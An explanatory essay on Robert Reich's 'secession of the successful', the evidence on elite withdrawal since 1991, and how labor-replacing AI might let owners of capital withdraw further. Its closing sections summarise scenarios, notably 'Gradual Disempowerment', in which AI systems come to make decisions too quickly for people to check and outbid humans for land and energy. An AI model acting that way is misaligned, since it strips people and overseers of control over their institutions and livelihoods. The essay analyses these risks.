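# Robert Reich's "secession of the successful" and the elites enriched by AI

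## What did Reich mean by the "secession of the successful"?

The "secession of the successful" is Robert Reich's name for the withdrawal of high earners from the institutions they share with the rest of the country and help pay for. Reich, an American political economist who later served as Bill Clinton's secretary of labor, presented the idea in an essay in *The New York Times Magazine* on January 20, 1991, and in his book *The Work of Nations* that same year. He was writing about engineers, lawyers and consultants in an economy of fax machines and container ships, but his reasoning is now relevant to people who grow rich from AI. Labor-replacing AI would do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, with robots where needed. If those who grew rich from AI came to own it, they might have no economic reason to care whether anyone else was healthy, educated or employed. Few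 writers on AI use Reich's phrase, though some have arrived at similar arguments independently.

### Three kinds of work

Reich sorted American jobs by what people do and by who, or what, could do it instead. In *The Nightmarish Future for American Jobs and Incomes Is Here* (2015), he revisited this scheme and the estimates he had made for 1990. Routine production is repetitive work, on an assembly line or in an office, and it accounted for about a quarter of all jobs. It includes typing data into computers. *Cents and Sensibility* (1991), the Los Angeles Times' review of the book, cited Reich's remark that the pay and treatment of data-entry workers resemble a textile worker's more than a computer designer's. In-person service is work that someone has to do face to face, such as selling in a shop, minding children, nursing the old or guarding a building. It made up about 30 percent of jobs.

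Reich called the remaining group symbolic analysts, people who earn their living by manipulating words, numbers and images to solve problems. They include engineers, lawyers, bankers and management consultants, and Reich admitted that he was one too. He estimated that they held 20 percent of American jobs.

Those shares add up to only about three quarters of jobs. In the book Reich assigned most of the rest to farmers, miners and people on government payrolls, who faced little foreign competition. A more important problem is that he treats symbolic analysts, who hold a fifth of jobs, as more or less the same people as the "fortunate fifth", who are the top fifth of earners. The overlap was large but not complete. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, for example, pointed out that book reviewers are symbolic analysts too.

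### How the top came loose

Reich argued that American incomes rose and fell together for a generation after the Second World War. In a 1991 interview with Brian Lamb on the cable channel C-SPAN, he said that some 500 corporations had produced about half of the gross national product in the 1950s, mostly by mass-producing standardized goods. These companies needed American workers to build products such as washing machines and American households to buy them.

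That arrangement began to break down in the mid-1970s. The home market for standard goods filled up, and container ships and satellite links let companies split production among the places where it cost least. According to a line Lamb read aloud from the book, between 1975 and 1990 the 500 largest industrial companies created no net new jobs, and their share of the labor force fell from 17 percent to under 10 percent.

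Routine workers took the blow directly. They now competed with telephone assemblers in Singapore and data processors in Barbados, two of Reich's examples that Commentary's *Bad Advice for the Democrats*, a hostile review, repeats. In-person workers had no rivals overseas, since nobody in Singapore can serve lunch in Cleveland, but laid-off factory workers came looking for the same jobs, and cash machines and self-service pumps took some of them away. Reich told C-SPAN that most production and non-supervisory workers earned about as much in 1991, after inflation, as in 1958. (The economist Richard McKenzie objected that figures of this kind leave out benefits and rest on a flawed price index.)

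Symbolic analysts' pay rose while other Americans' pay stalled, because the analysts' skills were now in demand worldwide. Reich expected that demand to keep exceeding supply. The analysts could also "work almost anywhere there exist a telephone, fax, modem, and airport," according to a line from the book quoted in Commentary.

Reich then turns from incomes to loyalties. McKenzie (1991), in *The First and Second Reich*, quotes the central passage, which says that the rest of the nation depends more than ever on the top, while "the fortunate fifth is becoming less and less dependent on them." For example, if the schools near an appliance plant were bad in 1955, the assemblers would make more mistakes, the machines would sell worse and the company's engineer would earn less. A tax for those schools was therefore partly an investment in the engineer's own salary. By 1991, the engineer's designs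 might be built in Asia and sold on four continents. As long as the engineer's own children went to school elsewhere, the local schools could decay without costing the engineer anything, so the same tax would now seem to the engineer like a gift to other people.

It is unclear how far this had gone by 1991. Exports were still less than 7 percent of American output, as Commentary pointed out, and many lawyers and accountants had never had a foreign client. Reich was describing a trend, but he sometimes wrote as if it were already complete.

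A majority could still have voted to tax the top fifth regardless of its wishes, but Reich gave several reasons why it had not. He thought that most people did not understand the tax code, that unions had grown too weak to mobilize them, and that many Americans believed anyone could get rich with enough effort. He also told C-SPAN that half of Americans, those lowest on the income scale, did not vote, while the top fifth voted, gave to campaigns and financed political action committees. Symbolic analysts could also move elsewhere, or move their money.

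### What the withdrawal looked like

Reich used "secession" to describe people who stay in the country but stop using, and then stop wanting to pay for, the things they used to share with everyone else. He said on C-SPAN that the top fifth were "in effect, seceding from the rest of the country," and added that it was happening gradually and that he did not mean to indict them.

Reich first described where the successful lived. High earners were gathering in suburbs with their own school systems, and marketers had noticed that zip codes were now the quickest way to find rich customers. He then turned to protection, observing in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *US Could Lose Middle Class* that security guards were among the fastest-growing occupations in the private sector and that prison guards were the fastest-growing in the public sector. In *Foreward* (Reich, 2022), which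 he wrote in the late 1990s, he said that some 3 million households lived in 20,000 gated communities, up from fewer than 2,000 such communities in 1970.

Recreation followed the same pattern, with health clubs, golf and tennis clubs and private pools replacing the public park. Economists call such a service a club good, meaning that paying members share it and nonmembers are excluded. A good suburban school is legally public but works much like a club good, because the price of a house in the district serves as the membership fee.

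Reich kept returning to this idea. As labor secretary, he warned University of Maryland graduates in 1995 about "the secession of the successful." The libertarian Cato Institute, which mocked the speech, reported his complaint that rich Americans were resisting having their taxes spent outside their own communities. In a 2013 article on OpEdNews, he described how the process reinforces itself. When public pools and schools deteriorate, families who can afford alternatives buy them. Those families then have less reason to vote to fund the public ones, which deteriorate further.

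Reich's account doesn't require anyone to be greedy, as an invented example of two towns shows. Each town has 1,000 homes and 500 pupils, and pays for its schools only from a property tax. Homes in the rich town are worth $400,000 each, and homes in the poor town $100,000. (Real districts also get state and federal money, which can narrow the gap in school funding.)

| | Rich town | Poor town |
|---|---|---|
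| Taxable property | $400 million | $100 million |
| Revenue at a 1 percent tax | $4 million | $1 million |
| Spending per pupil | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Tax rate needed for $8,000 per pupil | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Household's yearly bill at that rate | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Household's yearly bill if the towns form one district spending $8,000 per pupil | $6,400 | $1,600 |

At the same tax rate, a child in the rich town gets four times as much. To catch up, the poor town would have to tax its residents at four times the rate. If the towns merged into one district, a rate of 1.6 percent would give every child $8,000, and each household in the rich town would pay $2,400 a year more than it does alone. A couple can buy a house in the rich town "for the schools" without ever thinking about the poor one. Reich made the same point in an interview with the magazine editor A. J. Vogl about ten years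 later, saying that the best-off strike the best deals on schools and taxes and the poor settle for what remains, but "no one designed the system this way."

Businesses could widen the gap by bargaining for tax exemptions. If a factory worth $100 million opened in the poor town, the tax base would double and spending would rise to $4,000 per pupil. If the owner then threatened to move to the next town and won a full exemption, spending would fall back to $2,000. Reich told C-SPAN that corporations had paid 44 percent of local property taxes in 1960 and only 16 percent in 1991, and he blamed this kind of bargaining. Bargaining may not explain the whole drop, because a long rise in house prices would also shrink the business share.

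Reich's evidence at the national level was the income tax. He said in the same interview that if the tax had been as progressive in 1990 as it was in 1978, the top fifth would have paid about $96 billion more. He then put the figure for the top tenth alone at $93 billion. If both numbers are right, nearly all of the tax relief went to the top tenth, and a smaller and richer group than his slogan implied did most of the seceding, at least in taxes. Charity did not make up the difference, because the top fifth, according to Reich, had cut back their giving after the tax changes of 1986. He said many of them gave away a smaller share of their income than people in the middle or at the bottom.

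Reich's boldest claim was that the top fifth took home more in 1990 than the other four fifths combined. Census Bureau statistics on household income put the top fifth's share at about 47 percent that year, just short of the majority he claimed. They omit capital gains, which go mostly to the rich, so including those gains would bring the share closer to his figure.

### The remedy and what it rests on

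Reich was a free trader who did not want to bring back the old factories or shut out imports, and he thought it hardly mattered whether an American worked for Honda or General Motors. He argued that money and technology now cross borders easily, while a country's workers and roads mostly stay put, so a government should improve those. Good skills and infrastructure attract well-paid work from anywhere. Without them, a country has to compete on low wages and low taxes, and then it cannot afford the schools that would improve its workers' skills.

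He therefore proposed to restore the progressive income tax of 1978, cut military spending, and put the money into preschool, schools, job training and public works. He was also willing to borrow, but only for investment. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the plan would cost $2 trillion over 15 to 20 years and could raise the share of Americans able to compete internationally from 20 percent to as much as 55. That total roughly matches $96 billion a year for twenty years, which comes to $1.9 trillion.

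The politics were harder than the arithmetic, because Reich's book had explained why the top fifth no longer gained from other people's schooling, and now he needed them to pay for it. On C-SPAN he imagined readers asking why they should be optimistic if the rich have the money and will not invest it in the rest of America. He answered that Americans had pulled together in two world wars and the Depression, and had then rebuilt Europe and Japan, so with the right leadership they could do as much for one another. In the book he called this attitude "positive economic nationalism" and based it on the principle that citizens' obligations "extend beyond our economic usefulness to one another." Commentary thought the plea lame. It is at least consistent with his argument, because an appeal to usefulness will not work once usefulness has stopped holding people together.

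Reich did make one argument that appealed to the self-interest of the rich. He warned The Christian Science Monitor that in a society split in two, they would spend more and more of their income protecting themselves from everyone else. That gives them a reason to pay, but if they are frightened they might pay for guards instead of schools because guards seem cheaper.

The symbolic analysts of 1991 earned their money mainly by selling their time and skill, and they relied on other people's labor. Workers in Singapore assembled their telephones. Guards, nannies, cleaners and gardeners, many of them Americans from the in-person trades, kept their private enclaves running. A company that moves its assembly line abroad still needs assemblers, but they no longer have to be fellow citizens whose schools and hospitals its managers might have to help pay for.

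Reich assumed that human work would keep its value. In a later article for The American Prospect, he wrote that computers and robots could not do personal services, which call for care or attentiveness. He also wrote that the number of symbolic-analytic jobs had no necessary limit, because human ingenuity was unlimited. By 2015, however, he expected smart machines to replace many symbolic analysts as well, and the largest rewards to go to those who "create or invest in blockbuster ideas."

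## Did the successful withdraw as Reich said?

Some of the successful did withdraw, but "secession" is too strong a word for most of what happened. Since Reich wrote in 1991, private communities have multiplied, and private schools have come to draw their students from richer families. But the share of children in private schools fell for most of that time, income segregation rose and then largely fell back, and high earners now pay a larger share of federal taxes than they did in 1991.

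### Neighborhoods, gates and guards

The evidence that rich and poor Americans moved apart looks strong over the longest period. Bischoff found in *Growth in the Residential Segregation of Families by Income, 1970-2009* that 65 percent of families lived in middle-income neighborhoods in 1970, but 44 percent did by 2009. Affluent families were generally more isolated than poor ones.

Researchers disagree about what happened to income segregation after 2000, mostly for a technical reason. The Census Bureau stopped asking about income in the ten-year census and switched to a smaller survey, pooling five years of responses for neighborhood results. In smaller samples, chance alone makes neighborhoods look more different than they are. Reardon, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) corrected for this in *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?* and halved their earlier estimate of the rise among families.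 The sociologist John Logan's team, whose work appears in Brown University's *Income Segregation*, used confidential household records and found no overall upward trend.

Leung-Gagné and Reardon (2022), in *It is Surprisingly Difficult to Measure Income Segregation*, then pointed out two errors that push the other way. People misreport their incomes, which makes neighbors look less alike than they are, and pooling several years of answers has a similar effect. Their simplest measure, S, is the share of all variation in income that lies between neighborhoods instead of within them. S would be 0 if every neighborhood had the same average income, and 1 if all neighbors earned exactly the same. In a single-year survey, the figure researchers observe is roughly

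observed S = r × S × (n − 1)/n + 1/n

where r is the reliability of reported incomes and n is the number of households sampled per neighborhood. If the true S is 0.2, r is 0.8 and n is 100, researchers will observe about 0.17. If r is 0.9 and n is only 25, they will observe about 0.21.

Corrected for all three errors, the estimates for the 116 largest metropolitan areas show that segregation fell about 4 percent in the 1990s, then rose to 12 to 20 percent above its 1990 level by 2006–10, depending on the measure. By 2014–18 it was at most about 5 percent above that level, and it then rose slightly again. These estimates assume that people misreport their incomes to the same degree in every year. The timing fits Reich's argument poorly, because inequality grew substantially in the 1990s, when segregation fell, and only modestly in the years when segregation jumped.

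Families with children fit Reich's argument better. Reardon and colleagues still found a sharp rise in segregation among these families after correcting their estimates, and these are the households that buy homes for the schools. They have a financial reason to do so. According to the Minneapolis Fed, children of rich parents earn more as adults if they also grow up in a rich neighborhood, even when their parents invest the same amount in their education.

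Private government has spread much more steadily. The Foundation for Community Association Research, an industry body, estimates that homeowners' associations, condominiums and cooperatives housed about 30 million Americans in 1990 and more than 75 million by the mid-2020s. Members pay dues for services and amenities such as roads, lighting and pools, usually on top of their property taxes, and some have asked for money back. New Jersey law has long required towns to provide certain private communities with snow removal, street lighting and trash collection or reimburse them. That comes close to what Reich feared, but these associations now house more than a fifth of the population, so they can't all be enclaves of the rich.

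Gated communities are a similar case. The Census Bureau's housing survey counted about 7 million households in walled or fenced communities in 2001 and nearly 11 million in 2009. But renters were more likely than owners to live in them, often in ordinary apartment complexes.

The boom in private guards that Reich noticed seems to have leveled off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.1 million security guards in 2000 and about 1.2 million in 2023, so their number grew more slowly than the population. They outnumbered police patrol officers by a little under two to one in both years. Most guards work for businesses, hospitals and shopping centers, so the totals are weak evidence of how rich households protect themselves.

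### Who left the public schools?

The private share of all pupils, including those in prekindergarten, fell from 11.7 percent in 1995 to 9.8 percent in 2019, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Private elementary and secondary school enrollment*. Private enrollment should have grown if the successful were abandoning public education.

Private schools have grown since then. The National Center for Education Statistics counted 4.7 million private school pupils from kindergarten to twelfth grade in fall 2021, and *Characteristics of Private Schools in the United States* (Kincel, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) counted almost 5.1 million in 2023–24. A Cato Institute survey reports that programs subsidizing private schooling now enroll more than a million students, so some of these families differ from the people Reich described, who pay their own way and resent paying twice.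 Religious schools enroll 76 percent of private pupils, and 39 percent of private schools have fewer than 50 students, so the typical private school is not an academy for the rich.

Who attends private school, however, has changed in a way the totals don't show. Education Next's *Who Goes to Private School?* (2018) combined census data with several education surveys to estimate private elementary enrollment by family income. Among children at the 90th percentile, the rate slipped from 18 percent in 1968 to 16 percent in 2013, while among middle-income children it fell from 12 percent to 7. Catholic schools had been cheap because priests and nuns taught in them for little pay. As clergy grew scarce, more than a third of these schools closed between 1970 and 2010, and average tuition at the rest rose more than sixfold after inflation.

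Rich families also shifted toward nonsectarian private schools. The share of high-income children in these schools rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, although average tuition there had passed $22,000 by 2011. The successful stayed in private schools while middle-income families left them, but they did not leave public schools in growing numbers. Children from the two groups became less likely to meet in either system.

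### Taxes and giving

Reich's claim about taxes is weakest if it means that people with the highest incomes now pay a smaller share. The top fifth of households paid about 58 percent of all federal taxes in 1990 and about 70 percent in the late 2010s, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates. The top 1 percent paid 25 percent of the federal income tax alone in 1990 and 40 percent in 2022, according to Internal Revenue Service data.

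The top 1 percent's share of reported income also rose, from 14 percent to 22 percent. Their share of taxes grew by about the same factor, 1.6, so they paid more mainly because they earned more. Congress did raise the top income tax rate from 31 percent to 39.6 percent in 1993, when Reich was in the cabinet, and the rate has been 37 percent since 2018. These figures don't measure withdrawal from local taxes, which are the taxes that a move to a rich suburb affects.

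The record on charity is mixed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, using tax returns that itemized deductions, found that Americans earning $200,000 or more gave about 5 percent less of their income in 2012 than in 2006, while those earning under $100,000 gave about 5 percent more, which fits Reich's argument. But surveys by Indiana University's school of philanthropy show that the share of households giving anything fell from about two thirds in 2000 to about half in 2018, and charities have come to rely more on rich donors. Paul Schervish and John Havens also showed in 1995 that the popular belief that the poor are proportionally more generous comes largely from comparisons that leave out households that give nothing, including many poor ones.

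### Did the services fail first?

The Cato Institute accepted in 1995 that people were withdrawing and blamed the government. It argued that residents will buy walls and guards if a city cannot keep them safe, and schooling if its schools are bad. It also denied that only the rich were doing this, pointing to working-class neighborhoods in Los Angeles that had petitioned to close off their streets. In its view, the truly rich had always lived behind guards, and Reich was really complaining that more people could now afford to.

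Some of the school evidence supports Cato. Education Next reports that rich parents in cities rate their local public schools no higher than poorer city parents do, and rich city parents are the most likely to choose private schools. Rich suburban parents rate their public schools more highly and use them more. Private enrollment also slipped as public pupils narrowed the gap with private pupils in fourth-grade math. Crime trends support Cato less well. The violent crime rate fell by about 40 percent between 1991 and 2009, yet gated housing was still spreading at the end of that period.

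In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman had already described how departure and decline can feed each other. When a service gets worse, users can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the best at complaining, but they are also the first to leave if they can afford an alternative.

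In a hypothetical school of 100 families, ten attend the board meetings and badger the principal. When a good math teacher retires and the replacement is poor, those ten families move to a private school. The school has lost a tenth of its families and nearly all of its critics. A restaurant that lost a tenth of its customers would lose revenue and try to win them back, but a school whose budget depends little on enrollment can carry on as before. The next bad appointment then meets less resistance, and more families leave. Hirschman saw something similar in Nigeria, where the shippers most able to press the railways for better service switched to trucks, and the railways, which could count on public money, had little reason to improve.

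A critic who visits the school after a few rounds of departures will find families fleeing a bad service, as Cato said, but the earlier departures may have helped make it bad. This argument has limits, since families who leave can still vote, and a school that loses money with each pupil who leaves has a reason to respond. Education Next suggests that affluent parents with children in private schools may do less to improve public ones, but it does not measure this. The gap in math scores narrowed even though rich families kept using private schools at about the same rate, so their absence did not doom the schools they had left.

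### A mobile elite and an old inequality

McKenzie's 1991 article compared Reich's new book with his earlier one, *The Next American Frontier* (1983), which had warned of relentless national decline and proposed subsidies for companies that retrained workers or scrapped excess capacity. McKenzie noted that the government adopted almost none of these proposals, yet output grew by 27 percent over the 1980s. By 1991 Reich saw no reason to favor American corporations, but he never admitted that he had changed his mind. This is a fair complaint about Reich as a forecaster, but it doesn't show that his later account of high earners was wrong.

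McKenzie's other, more fundamental objection was that Reich's premise defeats his remedy. If symbolic analysts and their money can move anywhere, a government that tries to tax them will drive them out. The tax increase of 1993 suggests that he was wrong about people. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and the rich seldom move even between states. The sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues found in 2016 that about 2.4 percent of million-dollar earners did so each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. McKenzie was closer to right about capital. Many countries cut their corporate tax rates over the following decades, and the United States lowered its rate from 35 percent to 21 percent in 2017.

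In *American Inequality* (1995), Benjamin Schwarz doubted that there had ever been a more equal nation to secede from. He wrote that the richest 4 percent of New Yorkers owned about 63 percent of the city's wealth in 1828, and that the top fifth of American households received 46.2 percent of income in 1910. The Census Bureau's figure for 1990 is almost the same. He added that the division hardly changed in the six decades after 1910, but later research contradicts him. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez used tax records to show that the top tenth's share of income fell sharply around the Second World War and stayed low until the 1970s, the period Reich remembered.

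Schwarz also agreed with Reich more than his opening suggests. He wrote that earlier waves of growth had widened inequality but brought general benefits, whereas the forces enriching the most educated at the time were hurting nearly 45 percent of citizens. He thought Reich's training plan was probably the best available response, but that its cost of more than $170 billion a year made it politically impossible.

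### From the top fifth to the owners of capital

Other writers took up Reich's idea but objected to the withdrawal for different reasons. The historian Christopher Lasch, who borrowed Reich's symbolic analysts in *The Revolt of the Elites* (1995), saw it as a moral failing. He thought people who believe they have earned their place by merit feel they owe little to anyone else. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who also draws on Reich, worried about the loss of places where rich and poor meet. In his view, a public school that only the poor attend is a civic loss even if the rich still pay for it in full. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who used Reich's phrase as a chapter title in *Community* (2001), thought the successful were escaping from community itself because they no longer wanted the obligations that come with belonging anywhere.

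Reich also revised the idea. His 2005 article for The American Prospect divided symbolic analysts into two groups. Most were "national": accountants, engineers and other professionals who worked within one country's economy and had begun to face competition from graduates in China and India. A small "global" group of chief executives, bankers and partners in international firms ranked above them. Reich thought this group's position was safer because it depended on personal trust. No contract or legal system can fully cover a complicated deal across several countries, so dealmakers rely on people they know. A programmer in Bangalore cannot easily replace that network. Reich expected the gap in income and wealth between the two groups to become "a chasm."

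*The Real Class War* (American Affairs, 2019) argues that the decisive conflict is between the top 0.1 percent, who live mainly on capital gains, and at most the top 10 percent, who live mainly on professional work. It builds on Barbara Ehrenreich's history of the professional middle class rather than on Reich. From 1979 to 2016, incomes after taxes and transfers grew by 226 percent for the top 1 percent, 79 percent for the next 19 percent and 47 percent for the middle 60 percent.

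Professionals did pull away from the middle, as Reich said. Their income rose by about a fifth relative to the middle group's. But the top 1 percent's income rose by about four fifths relative to the professionals'. According to the essay, staying in the elite also became more expensive, with college tuition growing more than twice as fast as the incomes of the top 5 or 10 percent.

The very richest also differ from highly paid workers in how much tax they pay. Akcan Balkir, Emmanuel Saez and two colleagues estimated in 2025 that the 400 or so richest Americans paid about 24 percent of their income in total taxes in 2018–2020, while the highest-paid employees and professionals paid about 45 percent. The estimate for the richest counts the profits of companies they own as income.

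## What would change if elites no longer needed other people's labor?

Most of the people Reich described would lose the means to withdraw. Symbolic analysts could afford private schools and expensive suburbs because employers worldwide wanted their skills, and labor-replacing AI would do the same work for less. Only people who live on income from what they own could still withdraw.

### Who could still withdraw?

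In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) expect large white-collar firms to shed staff from the bottom up. Firms would first stop hiring juniors, because AI would do entry-level work more cheaply. They would then lay off the juniors they have, and later the managers, until only the top executives remained. Drago and Laine acknowledge that unions, regulation and cautious bosses could slow this down.

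Some professionals have capital to fall back on. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) found that about 30 percent of the top tenth of Americans, or 3 percent of the population, are in the top tenth by salary, by income from capital and by total income. The share has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1 percent, because the rich there seldom work for a wage, and doctors and lawyers seldom own enough to count as top capitalists. The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, puts the American group's capital income at about $20,500 per person, or more than $80,000 a year for a family of four. These Americans can draw on their investments if they lose their jobs, and they still have their salaries when the stock market has a bad year.

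That protection works well against temporary losses. If AI ended the salaries for good, the family would have to live on its $80,000, which is comfortable but would not pay for many private services. Its investments might earn more as profits rose at the expense of wages, so some of these families could end up richer. The 60 percent of American households with negligible capital income could not gain this way. Reich's fortunate fifth could therefore shrink to 3 percent of the population or less.

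Fortune (2026) reported little sign of this so far. It called the vulnerable elite a myth and argued that AI had mainly rewarded people who were already ahead. But Milanović (2026) wrote in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* that AI currently seems to replace labor more than it assists it. His first example was software programmers, who are typical symbolic analysts.

Owners still depend on talented people even when they could do without most other workers. An investor with a billion dollars has to find a good founder, and good founders are rare, hard to recognize and often more attached to their own projects than to money. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this obstacle, because an investor could copy a brilliant AI researcher as many times as the available computers allowed. Money would then buy results directly, and a poor but gifted person would have nothing scarce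 to sell. Laine first made this argument in an essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

The ranking of fortunes might then stop changing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, argues that if AI does all the work, including starting companies, and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate. A family with $100,000 and a family with $100 million might both become a thousand times richer, but the second would still have a thousand times as much as the first.

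### How owners could do without everyone else

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho gives the most detailed account of how such owners could withdraw. He presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and accepts that AI might bring abundance and freedom instead.

His argument begins with the end of mutual dependence between classes. Elites supported public schools and hospitals partly because their businesses needed skilled, healthy workers. When earlier machines took over heavy physical work, people moved into jobs that required thinking. If AI takes over the thinking too, there may be no better jobs to move into. The economist Philip Trammell compares capital to hammers and labor to hands. Hammers are worth little without hands to use them, so as the rich accumulated hammers, they bid up the price of hands. If hammers could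 swing themselves, workers would lose this source of rising wages.

Unrest would also do elites less harm. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Robots do not strike, and AI can help the police find dissidents. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after protests and that the purchases reduce unrest. He adds that people absorbed in virtual worlds may not protest at all. But Peter Turchin, who studies political instability, points out that popular anger rarely becomes a revolution unless members of the elite break away to lead it. AI could create many such leaders by putting lawyers and managers out of work, so unrest might grow more dangerous before surveillance made it less dangerous.

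The next step is for rich households to stop buying and selling. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothing, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow food and cotton on the family's land and do the housework. The family would live as well as before without needing customers or staff.

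The government would lose its revenue from all this activity. Corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes apply when money changes hands, but when the family's robots grow its dinner, nobody earns a wage or makes a sale. Gross domestic product would also stop being a useful measure, since it mostly counts what people buy and sell.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. A government can tax land, factories and robots even if their owners sell nothing, much as American towns already tax houses. Few families could make their own computer chips or mine their own metals. Carvalho says only that households could become partly self-sufficient, and suggests that the elite might trade critical resources among themselves. A government strong enough to collect taxes could still tax those trades.

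With less public money and less interest in public services, elites would turn more public goods into club goods, which only members can use. Reich had seen this happen to swimming pools and parks. Carvalho expects the same to happen to scientific research, especially on genetic engineering and slowing aging, so new knowledge might also be restricted to members.

Finally, the sense of belonging to one society would fade. Carvalho compares the AI-enriched elite with feudal lords, who were brutal but could not avoid the people beneath them. Lords specialized in violence and did not grow their own food, so they protected peasants in return for labor. A lord also dealt constantly with a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to treat them in certain ways. A family served by robots would have none of these relationships. The engineer Reich described in 1991 still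 employed a nanny and a gardener, and so at least knew some people from outside the top fifth.

Carvalho therefore doubts that governments would pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular payment with no work required. In his scenario, elites have less reason to keep democracy and more power to end it, while the usual vision of a leisured society assumes that democracy survives. At the extreme, he thinks elites might see no reason for the rest of humanity to exist. That would take much more than indifference, since people who have no use for others do not usually want them dead. But neglect alone would be dangerous if most people had no income and the elite controlled the land and energy.

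### What would an elite still pay for?

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from the withdrawal Reich described. Suppose a school system costs an elite 10 in taxes. In return, the elite may gain skilled workers, avoid unrest, keep customers who can afford its products, and satisfy any concern it has for other people. It supports the schools only if these benefits are together worth more than 10.

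| | Factory at home | Factory abroad | Labor-replacing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Avoided unrest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kept customers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concern for others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A self-interested elite pays for local schools while its factories are at home, because the schools train its workers. When production moves abroad, local schools supply fewer of those workers and the elite stops supporting them, as Reich described. But the foreign factories still need people who can read instructions and repair machines, so the owners now have a reason to want good schools in Singapore, for example. AI that replaces labor could remove this reason for wanting good schools in any country.

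The elite could still support the schools if another gain grew or the cost fell. If concern for others rose from 0 to 8, the total gain under AI would be 11. If AI tutors brought the cost down to 2, avoiding unrest would be reason enough to pay, although Carvalho expects that gain to shrink as well. The example also treats the elite as a single person, but each owner would prefer that the others paid, so even a total gain of 12 might not produce schools without a government that could make everyone contribute.

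### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine use these governments as a model for what they call the "intelligence curse," in which powerful actors who earn from AI instead of people lose their incentive to invest in people. The name adapts "resource curse," economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

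Drago and Laine argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools because educated citizens earn more, while one that sells oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes, paid mostly by AI companies, grew to a share like those, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

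But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

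Neither ruler needed an educated public to sell oil, so dependence on labor cannot explain the gap. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. In the invented example, avoiding unrest would have been worth far more to Oman's sultan than to Equatorial Guinea's president. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Rulers who do not need people's labor may neglect them, but fear of revolt or good institutions can prevent this.

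Drago and Laine expect AI to be harder to manage than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials. AI would not run out and could do those jobs too. They also see a precedent in ancient warfare, when the scarcity of bronze let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield. Iron let rulers arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became more equal. Armed drones under central control could return the advantage to a few. If so, Oman's example is not very reassuring, because its people did well only while the ruler had to fear them.

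### A withdrawal that nobody intends

Carvalho's elite stays in charge of its robots, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that owners might lose control too. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because companies, armies and governments need people to run them. States introduced mass schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed trained workers and willing soldiers.

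As AI improves, companies have a reason to give it more work and more decisions, because competitors that do so will move faster. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. This competition means the shift could continue even if everyone involved wished people well. Companies that profit from it would also have more money to lobby for it. Eventually, AI systems might decide what to build and whom to fund too quickly for anyone to check, and the owners would be rich on paper but make few of the decisions.

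People need not become poorer for this to happen. In the milder version of the scenario, they live well on investments or government payments while their influence dwindles. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Reich also thought nobody had designed the withdrawal he described, but his successful Americans knew what they wanted and mostly got it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, even the owners might not get what they want.

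*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for a few essential tasks, those people could bargain for a share of everything that depended on their work.

None of these writers builds the argument on Reich. Milanović and Gilman begin with James Burnham, who predicted in 1941 that managers would replace capitalists. Carvalho cites Robert Putnam and Charles Murray on the separation of American social classes. Drago and Laine start from oil states, and Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's work on how states came to depend on their citizens. The phrase "secession of the successful" seems to appear rarely in writing on AI. The writers' similar conclusions are not independent confirmation of Reich, because they share the premise that the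 powerful look after people mainly because they need them, and they have not all worked separately. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, reviewed drafts of *The Intelligence Curse*.

### What these authors would do

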